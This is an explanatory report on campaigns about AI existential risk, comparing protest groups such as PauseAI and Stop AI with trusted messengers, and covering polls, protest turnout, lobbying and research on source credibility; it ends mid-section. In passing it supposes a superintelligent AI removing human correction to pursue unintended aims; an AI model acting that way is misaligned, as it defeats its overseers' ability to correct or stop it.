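# Protest groups and trusted messengers in campaigns about AI risk

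## What are the two strategies, and why are there two?

Campaigns about AI risk try to make the public and governments take seriously the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will do catastrophic harm. They began among researchers and donors, and since 2023 they have also addressed ordinary citizens. Campaigners have done this in two ways. Some build protest organisations, which gather members behind one demand and hold street protests for it. Others look for trusted messengers, people whom an audience trusted before the subject of AI came up, and ask them to pass on the warning.

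### The worry

The campaigns concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are being developed at a given time. Engineers train such a system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what aims, if any, the training has produced. Supervisors can correct a system or switch it off while it is weaker than they are. But campaigners fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. If such a system pursued something its makers did not intend, human correction would be an obstacle it might be able to remove. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them want a pause, usually set by international treaty, that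 would halt the development of more powerful frontier AI until stated safety conditions are met.

How many experts share the worry depends on the question. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the strategy page of a protest group, says that 86% of AI researchers believe the problem of controlling AI is real and important. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* says that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Both can be true, since a problem can be real without being imminent. Opinion inside the industry has also shifted. By October 2026, leaders of companies building frontier models were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.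 President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

### What counts as what

A protest organisation recruits members around one cause and uses public demonstrations, along with other tactics, to press one main demand. PauseAI is an example, and its one demand is a global halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. A think tank with staff but no members is not a protest organisation, and neither is a trade union that marches about both AI and pensions.

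A trusted messenger is someone who passes on a campaign's warning to an audience that already believes them for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Whether someone is a trusted messenger depends on the audience. A paediatrician may be one to the parents in her practice but not to software engineers.

Private lobbying, by contrast, means pressing officials or companies out of public view, relying on access and expertise. The distinction blurs in practice, because PauseAI wants every volunteer to become an amateur lobbyist who emails politicians, meets them and stays in touch. But this is one tactic of a group that, unlike a lobbying firm, also has members and holds demonstrations.

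Paid advertising differs from using a trusted messenger because the sponsor buys the space and chooses the words, and the audience doesn't assume that the owner of the space vouches for them. Sponsored videos blur this distinction. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid for an episode of SciShow, a science channel run by the YouTube star Hank Green. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the episode has 1.8 million views. Green told the paper he leans toward thinking it is silly to believe AI would kill us. But viewers come to the channel because they already trust its presenters on science, so the presenters fit the definition of trusted messengers even though ControlAI paid for the episode. How much trust they lose by accepting payment is an empirical question.

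When a famous scientist speaks at a march, the organisers are protesting, and she is a trusted messenger to anyone watching at home who already respected her work. Both labels apply, one to the group and the other to the person. She adds little for the marchers, who were already convinced. The case gets harder if she campaigns for years, because a growing part of the public will know her only as a campaigner, and their trust in her will not rest on anything outside the campaign.

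A volunteer from a protest organisation who talks about AI to her own congregation may have learned from the organisation what to say. But the congregation believes her because she taught their children or sat with them in hospital, and this makes her a trusted messenger there. If she gave the same talk at a church where nobody knew her, she would be speaking only as a campaigner.

Former company employees are probably the hardest group to classify. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic, a leading AI company, in 2022 after working there as a security engineer, and later launched Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. At a gathering of online creators in Berkeley, which The Philadelphia Inquirer covered, Ladish described starting conversations as an AI researcher in bars, airports and Ubers, and said people were keen to hear more when told "I think we might all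 die." Ladish's credibility comes from technical work, which fits the definition of a trusted messenger. But Ladish's current job is part of the campaign, so a sceptical listener may discount the warning.

### From the inside game to the public

For about a decade the movement hardly spoke to the public. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants meant to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the resulting pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this approach the "inside game".

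In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The leading laboratories did not pause. In May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The company heads could sign probably partly because the statement didn't demand a halt. Its influence came almost entirely from who had signed it, so it was already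 an example of the trusted-messenger strategy.

The letter led more directly to protest. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the group's name to the letter. The Future of Life Institute has since become the group's largest single funder. The first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and many others followed in several countries. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US.

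Meanwhile, the insiders had successes. Transformer lists President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and the transparency and testing requirements in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. All of these came after the letter and the statement, so it is hard to say how much public alarm contributed to them. They also proved fragile, as President Trump rescinded the order and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. In August 2025, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on American elections, launched with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the AI industry.

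Campaigners who already distrusted the companies took this as a reason to recruit large numbers of people. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that the lesson of the climate movement was not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. PauseAI's own reasoning starts from the race between developers. A company that slows down alone loses customers, and a country that does so loses economic and strategic power, so even a politician who understands the danger may prefer to carry on. PauseAI therefore wants a halt that binds everyone, and sees two ways to get one. Governments could sign a treaty, as they did for blinding laser weapons and for the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. Or a halt could start at a bottleneck in the supply of AI chips, since Nvidia designs nearly all of the chips used for training and TSMC manufactures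 them with machines from ASML. Both routes require governments or companies to do something that costs them money, and PauseAI hopes to make them do it by having a large number of citizens ask for it.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, in which a small founding group built popular support while also lobbying Parliament. The campaign is an encouraging example of what an organised public can do, but it took longer than people who expect superintelligence soon think they have. Parliament banned the slave trade twenty years after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and full abolition took about three decades more.

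Other campaigners started from the public's lack of awareness. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, sees a "massive awareness gap" with the public and notes that people now get much of their information from online creators. Ladish had concluded that there was plenty of research on AI evading control but that the field lacked people to explain it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. If people start with those priorities, a placard demanding a treaty offers a solution to a problem they have not thought much about, and somebody they already listen to seems a better person to introduce it. The AI companies' own executives are poorly placed to do so, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*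 (2026) found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in them.

Doubts about mass politics pushed in the same direction. The writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that a popular movement would fall into crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and would associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Elmore has conceded a simpler difficulty, which is that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The two strategies still overlap. PauseAI also makes videos and gives talks, and people in both camps disagree about whether to work inside or outside institutions.

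### Opinion and salience

PauseAI holds that most people already want AI slowed down, so public support isn't what is missing. Miotti says the public is largely unaware. Much of the apparent conflict goes away if we distinguish opinion, which is what people think about an issue when asked, from salience, which is how high the issue ranks among the problems they consider important. A voter can sincerely tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still vote based on the price of groceries.

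PauseAI has a good case on public opinion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The majority held among both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue, with 23% trusting the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. The majority also predates that autumn's alarming news. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% had already said "too quickly" in February, even though respondents could answer "not sure" and 16% did.

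Poll answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September about concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned. YouGov asked about concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, without specifying which technology or saying "potentially", and only 41% were concerned. When pollsters for The Argument, an American magazine, asked registered voters in May and June 2026 whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 27% said yes. The surveys also differ in date and sample, but it makes sense that the mildest question drew the most agreement. People can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely, so the 73% is not a count of people who expect a catastrophe.

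The public also prefers a milder remedy than the protesters do. When Quinnipiac offered people four options, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, which is close to PauseAI's demand. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reported as its headline finding that Americans want to slow development, not stop it. These figures suggest that a slowdown is broadly popular and that a large minority supports a full halt, whereas De Simone has called a pause itself "broadly popular".

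The campaigns are weak on salience, though how weak again depends on the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that just 6% of the 3,008 voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but still left AI off the list. Only about 2% therefore thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6% must have ranked AI highly for some other reason. The title's "don't care" goes too far, however, because voters limited to two issues can leave out a third that matters to them.

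A looser question gave a higher number in the autumn. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections, and respondents could name many. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) has the results:

| Issue | Share naming it among the most important |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
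| Health care | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Some of the rise from 6% to 35% may be real, after a September full of warnings about rogue AI agents, but the change of question could explain most of it. The ranking of the top issues is not in doubt. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Gallup's October survey also put the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84% of registered voters call the economy very important to their vote.

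Campaigners about existential risk also can't count the 35% as theirs. Some of those people were probably thinking of data centres. In a Quinnipiac poll, 72% of adults said they would oppose one in their community, and 30% of voters polled by Gallup rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. Others were probably thinking about work. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock.

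## What do the groups campaigning for a pause do?

Several organisations are trying to turn this scattered concern into pressure for a halt. They disagree about what should stop, what would allow it to resume, and whether members may break the law.

### Six groups and their demands

| Group | Main demand | Most confrontational regular tactic |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty pausing frontier AI until people know how to build it safely | Lawful protests |
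| PauseAI US | A treaty halting frontier AI | Lawful protests |
| Stop the AI Race | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence | Rallies at company offices |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules | Walkouts |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Blockades that end in arrests |

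PauseAI is a federation whose national groups, such as PauseAI UK and PauseAI Germany, raise their own money. A central body, PauseAI Global, helps new groups start. According to two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023, across more than 15 countries. That is less than 1% of what the pro-industry super PACs had at their launch in 2025.

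Under PauseAI's plan, an international agency would decide when developers could safely go ahead with more powerful systems. A large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system, which would give bargaining power to countries that feared missing out on the benefits. Da Rui and Fournes see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and would back a better one if somebody found it. They keep to a single demand because they think people can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies.

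PauseAI US, Holly Elmore's organisation, has separate leadership and only informal ties with the others. It refuses to work with AI companies because it thinks insiders are too easily captured by the industry they want to restrain. Elmore favours moral confrontation in public argument, but the group tells volunteers to stay nonviolent and obey the law strictly. It had about 30 local groups in early 2026 and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year.

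Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area started Stop AI in 2024. The group wants a ban with no end date and practises civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and nonviolently in protest. Da Rui and Fournes explain how PauseAI differs from such groups using four roles that Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, argued a lasting movement needs. Citizens treat the concern as normal and legitimate, reformers draft policy and brief officials, change agents organise ordinary people, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. PauseAI counts itself among the change agents and holds protests to show how many people care and how seriously. Its leaders worry that a change agent will lose credibility if the public mistakes it for a rebel. The worry is reasonable, since a passer-by who sees placards outside an AI company probably can't tell which role the protesters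 intend to play. PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Pull the Plug all rule out violence, but a threat in 2025 and a firebombing in 2026 have put that commitment under scrutiny.

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who had made a documentary about a failed California AI safety bill, founded Stop the AI Race. Its demand is narrower than PauseAI's in that it names the two governments that would have to sign first.

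Irreplaceable and Pull the Plug start from harms that AI is already causing or is accused of causing, such as lost jobs and the effects of data centres. Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, and they wanted federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including the Women's March, National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. On the same page, Irreplaceable makes the case about extinction using warnings from people inside the AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

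The British group Pull the Plug campaigns for citizens' assemblies on AI, not strictly for a pause. Its *About Us* page calls on the government to fund these assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then make binding decisions about how AI is developed and used. The founders describe themselves there as neither against technology nor anti-AI. An assembly could vote to speed AI up, which PauseAI would regard as a disaster, though Pull the Plug would at least have got the process it asked for.

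### Emails, training and open letters

Writing to a representative takes the least effort of anything supporters are asked to do. PauseAI has a tool for it called Activoice, and da Rui and Fournes say that such tools let people register concern in a minute without writing their own argument. A message sent that quickly is weaker evidence of commitment than one that takes an evening to write. Da Rui and Fournes answer that expert briefers supply the argument, so the emails only need to show that voters care. They leave face-to-face meetings to more experienced volunteers, who can make a longer case and answer questions.

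PauseAI UK wants to have 20 volunteers in every parliamentary constituency who email their MP and then attend a meeting together. That would take 13,000 people across the 650 constituencies. In spring 2026 the group had about 100 people who would fairly reliably come to events when asked, and about 20 who gave more than three hours a month to work behind the scenes. Joseph Miller, its director, guessed that it had a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers who each give five hours a month before AI transforms society, rising to about 50% if it could afford ten staff.

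PauseAI trains organisers at conferences called PauseCon. The first, in London in June 2025, brought together about 60 volunteers from around the world. Some of them went home and started their own projects, and PauseAI Germany organised a petition that 150 German professors signed. The second, in Brussels in February 2026, combined two days of workshops with a public conference inside the European Parliament. Speakers there included Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the parliament who helped write the EU's AI Act.

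PauseAI US ran its own PauseCon in Washington in 2026, where volunteers trained and then lobbied Congress. Local organisers first described what had worked for them. One had talked to people queuing for a music festival, and another had followed up with a representative's office for weeks until the staff came round. Volunteers then practised for meetings with congressional offices, which the conference organisers had arranged for at least 60 people. They were to open by asking the member of Congress to support a global treaty and publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction. If an office would not go that far, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator that would have the government test advanced AI systems. They were also to ask members of relevant committees to hold a hearing.

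The script prepared volunteers to answer the objection about China by saying that China's government doesn't want to lose control of AI either, that the United States and the Soviet Union made agreements during the Cold War, and that the narrow supply chain for chips would make cheating easier to detect. Most of the meetings were with staff rather than members of Congress. Staff are polite to visitors as part of their job, so it is hard to tell how well the meetings went. PauseAI US told its volunteers to treat each meeting as the first of several.

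An open letter needs fewer people than a lobbying campaign, if they are the right people. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published one addressed to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and signed by 63 British politicians. The letter accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises leading developers made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The complaint concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, which Google had released without first giving the UK AI Security Institute a chance to examine it.

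PauseAI UK used the letter to make a smaller complaint rather than ask for a pause. It chose one that politicians could sign without endorsing a treaty and whose factual basis journalists could check. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK points to the timing, but Google may well have had other reasons, and the institute had been asking for access to models since long before the letter.

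The letter also gave PauseAI UK a list of politicians to go back to. Several signatories spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that the group had proposed. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects but don't vote on laws. PauseAI UK sent every MP a memo for it and drafted some of the speeches, and Miller believes that three MPs used the group's notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later put forward an amendment to a cyber security bill at the group's suggestion. But not all 63 signatories are active allies. When PauseAI UK screened Trazzi's documentary in Parliament that October, two MPs and one member of the House of Lords came, along with four or five staff.

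### Marches and walkouts

The groups' public demonstrations have mostly been small, and the larger ones are recent.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels, at Microsoft's office | PauseAI | A handful |
| 2023 | London, at Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | 2 |
| 21 November 2024 | London | PauseAI | 10 |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Over 300 |
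| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, at a technology conference | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, at OpenAI | Irreplaceable | About two dozen |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco, at OpenAI | Stop the AI Race | About 150 |
| 21 November 2026 | Not reported | PauseAI | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London, to Downing Street | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds |

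The count for the first protest comes from *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026), published by Intelligibberish, a minor website. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that another campaigner, Alistair Stewart, had organised the first British protest and that only Miller turned up. PauseAI made up for small crowds by holding protests in many places at once. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced demonstrations for 21 October 2023 at seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, The Hague and Melbourne. In November 2024, PauseAI recorded ten people at a London protest, where they asked the government to come back from a summit in San Francisco with a treaty.

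Crowds at PauseAI UK's London protests grew after the group began paying staff to organise them. The organisers have learned that a conference or talk fills up more easily than a protest, so they schedule the two close together and ask the audience at the talk or conference to sign up for the protest. The march on 28 February 2026 was also the group's first with a coalition. PauseAI (2026) reports that more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, then met in the style of a citizens' assembly to discuss what responsible AI development should look like.

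The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. This is a much smaller request than a treaty, because a chief executive can do it without halting anything, but PauseAI hoped it would be a first step toward a treaty. PauseAI said that Hassabis had already agreed in principle. Intelligibberish quotes his condition, "if there was international collaboration", and no such collaboration existed. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, told the crowd that groups with different worries had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

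Nobody knows exactly how many people were at the march. PauseAI UK estimated 300 and Pull the Plug estimated 500, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) described marching with "thousands of other people". PauseAI UK tries to estimate the largest number present at any one moment, which gives a lower figure than counting everyone who joined at some point, and its organisers could never see the whole crowd from one place. Its estimate is probably still the safest of the three, since it had every reason to report a big crowd but gave the lowest number. Registrations are no better a guide, because PauseAI's event page for the march showed 92 people as going.

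Interest jumped in September 2026, after Hubinger's warning and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. On 15 September, campaigners demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street for stronger safeguards. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) tied the protest directly to Hubinger's figure. Within days, Foot reported, tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign, and Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks". On 17 September, about two dozen protesters came to a Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The two numbers come from different cities and groups, but a gap is to be expected because signing up online takes much less time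 than attending a rally on a Thursday morning.

Joining a walkout takes even more commitment, because people leave work or class and may lose pay or get into trouble. Irreplaceable called one for Tuesday 20 October. It collected sign-ups on its website and then told people their nearest location. KQED reported rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Their signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". If all 50 sites had drawn a similar crowd, the national total would have been about 1,200. San Francisco may not have been typical, because many of its residents work for AI companies, and because students risk less by walking out of a lecture than employees do by walking out of a shift.

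Stop the AI Race drew a bigger crowd of about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters on Saturday 14 November, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a Greek report that relied on a correspondent for the news agency AFP. The organisers chose the date because President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen the following week, and they called on the two to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, argued at the rally, as PauseAI does, that a company or country that slows down alone only falls behind.

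The largest number in the table, around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November, has the weakest support. It comes from Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, which reports that PauseAI called the rally its largest to date. Mills, who writes for a trade website, mentions the rally in one paragraph of an article about another march and gives neither a city nor a method of counting. A crowd of that size is plausible after September's surge in sign-ups, but the number could also be PauseAI's own total and could cover several cities.

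Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to march in London on 5 December, starting at the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place, with blocs for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student groups. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, described hundreds of people and giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills adds that the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion helped to organise the march, that it ended at Downing Street, and that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Pull The Plug had scheduled a people's assembly for four o'clock to discuss the results of what its *Let People Control AI* calls the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. The organisers' main complaints were about surveillance, misinformation, data centres and the power of technology companies, so the marchers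 can't all be assumed to support a pause on frontier AI.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and asked the company to end its race toward more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to do the same.

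The London strikers deliberately made a demand that was easier to meet than Reichstadter's, because DeepMind would have had to act on its promise only if its competitors also stopped. A hunger striker has to demand something the target can do, since otherwise the strike ends only when the striker's health forces it to. Neither company gave in. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons and Sheremet after a little over two weeks, while Reichstadter went on for about a month.

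Stop AI uses the most disruptive tactics of these groups. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and the road outside, and have refused to move when the police told them to. Officers arrested three of them at one such protest in February 2025. A blockade like this delays employees for a few hours at most, so it can't slow AI development by itself. The protesters count on the arrests and the trials that follow to attract attention.

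The defendants planned to argue in court that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm, which would require a jury to hear about the danger of extinction. In November 2025, an investigator for their public defender walked onstage during a talk in San Francisco by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and served him with a subpoena to testify. Few people would have heard about the blockade without the incident on stage. PauseAI and PauseAI US avoid illegal protests because they want officials to see their members as ordinary voters, and a criminal record would make that harder.

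### How long would a march of a million take?

PauseAI UK has written that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. It has also described a future in which a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause.

If the crowd grew from 300 on 28 February 2026 to 1,000 on 21 November, it multiplied by 3.33 in 8.7 months. That is 1.74 doublings, since 2 to the power of 1.74 is 3.33, so the doubling time is five months. This is faster than PauseAI UK's own rate, at which 300 people would have become about 710 by 21 November.

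Growing from 1,000 to a million takes almost exactly ten doublings. That is 50 months if each doubling takes five months, which puts the march in January 2031, or 70 months if each takes seven, which puts it in September 2032. Either date would be uncomfortably late for campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years.

We should put very little weight on these dates, because two points can't show that growth is exponential. A straight line fits them just as well, and a crowd growing by 700 people every 8.7 months would take more than a thousand years to reach a million.

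The starting figure is also uncertain. PauseAI UK thinks that about half of the February marchers came for Pull the Plug, so its share may have been nearer 150, though some people came for both. Growth from 150 to 1,000 would mean doubling every 3.2 months, and at that rate there would be a million marchers in less than three years. If we use Pull the Plug's estimate of 500, the crowd doubled once in 8.7 months, and reaching a million would take more than seven years. If the November rally took place outside London, or in several cities, the two numbers aren't comparable and the calculation is meaningless.

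The crowd outside OpenAI in San Francisco grew from about 24 on 20 October to about 150 on 14 November, but differences between the two events probably explain most of the increase. The second was on a Saturday, a week before a presidential summit, and had a different organiser. Extrapolating from the two counts gives an absurd result, because doubling every nine or ten days would bring the crowd to a million by the middle of March 2027.

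Turnout depends heavily on how hard the organisers work. Miller put much less time into a protest in February 2025 than into others, and fewer people came. So rising turnout may partly reflect PauseAI UK's growing staff rather than growing public alarm. September's news also boosted turnout, which may not happen again every few months. Miller has said that people shouldn't take the seven-month figure seriously as a specific number, and that it shows only that protests are growing and the growth is speeding up.

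PauseAI doesn't really expect to reach a million people by steady doubling. In PauseAI UK's scenario, a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens millions of people, and volunteers then send the sign-up page to everyone they know. Da Rui and Fournes take a similar idea from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a sudden surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual base as a "moment of the whirlwind". On this view, the small protests of 2026 matter mainly as preparation, because a group can only use such a moment if it already has organisers, local branches and a demand that people recognise. The theory is hard to test before a disaster happens, and until then it could be used to excuse almost any turnout.

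Irreplaceable's model is the march of 12 June 1982, when about a million people filled Central Park in New York to call for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The American freeze campaign was then only about two years old. It grew so fast because peace groups, churches and unions joined it and brought their existing members, and because the United Nations was holding a special session on disarmament in the city. Irreplaceable has also tried to draw on existing groups, and lists 18 partners. Most of them have other causes too, and the list doesn't show how many of their members would leave work on a Tuesday for this one.

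## Why might people believe a pastor, a scientist or a neighbour about AI risk?

The churches and unions that joined the nuclear freeze campaign could call on people who already trusted them. Campaigners who use trusted messengers rely on the same kind of trust, though they usually ask people only to take a warning seriously, at least at first. Since the 1940s, social scientists have studied why this can work, and not all of their findings support recruiting famous people, as AI campaigns have tended to do.

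### From the news to the neighbours

In 1944 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published *The People's Choice*, a study of how American voters made up their minds. According to *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery* (Centola, 2020), the study found that campaign messages reached only a small fraction of people, perhaps 5%, who passed them on to friends, neighbours and relatives. The researchers called these people opinion leaders. At the time, most people assumed that radio and newspapers influenced voters directly. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz later studied 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, to see who influenced whom. A woman's influence depended on her social status, the groups she belonged to, the people she was close to, and the subjects her acquaintances thought she knew about.

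In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the follow-up research and concluded that it largely confirmed the original idea but also refined it a good deal. A field experiment in Boston in the 1960s was less encouraging, though its results were far from definitive. The media have also changed since then, and people no longer all hear the same few broadcasts.

An opinion leader in this sense is an ordinary person, such as a sister-in-law who follows the news closely. Centola points out that Katz and Lazarsfeld would have classed Oprah Winfrey as a broadcast channel, and a YouTube creator with a million subscribers would presumably count as one too. If the theory holds for AI, a television interview with Geoffrey Hinton matters mostly because a few viewers bring it up at work the next day.

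### Expertise and good faith

Whether the colleagues at work believe what they hear depends partly on what they think of its source. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured this effect by giving Yale history students booklets of four short articles, each with a name at the end. The same article had a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The table shows the share who moved towards the article's conclusion minus the share who moved away from it.

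| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | Robert Oppenheimer, physicist | 36.0% | Pravda, Soviet newspaper | 0.0% |
| Steel shortage | A government planning bulletin | 22.9% | An anti-union columnist | −3.8% |
| Antihistamine drugs | A medical journal | 22.6% | A popular picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Future of cinemas | Fortune magazine | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
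| Average | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, so the name affected only whether they accepted what they read. The gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune on cinemas. With about 30 readers on each side, that may be chance, but the students may also have thought that a film columnist would know about cinemas. The effect of a bad name also wore off over four weeks, as students tended to remember the content apart from its source and came to accept material they had discounted at first. The main analysis covered only 61 students, on subjects that few of them probably cared about deeply, so the percentages are unlikely to be the same for AI.

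In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) studied what people judge when they judge a source. They had 237 people read a made-up blog post by a scientist about a drug meant to sharpen thinking, then rate the scientist on pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three groups: expertise, integrity (honesty and fairness) and benevolence (concern for other people). Expertise and benevolence were only moderately correlated, at 0.37, so a reader could easily think a scientist competent without thinking the scientist meant well. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people generally rate scientists as competent but often see them as lacking warmth.

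Churchgoers may be sure that their pastor cares about them but doubt that the pastor knows anything about neural networks. A scientist probably has the opposite problem. A pastor who quotes a scientist might be more convincing than either of them alone.

People are also more likely to doubt a speaker's good faith when the speaker asks for something. *Controversy matters* describes an experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported findings, and thought so more strongly when the scientist argued for a solution. Some listeners will probably react the same way to an AI researcher who calls for a treaty.

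### Why one trusted person may not be enough

A football score can spread when each person hears it from just one source. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that behaviour involving sacrifice, risk or controversy often spreads differently, because people wait until two or more of their contacts have taken it up. They call this a complex contagion.

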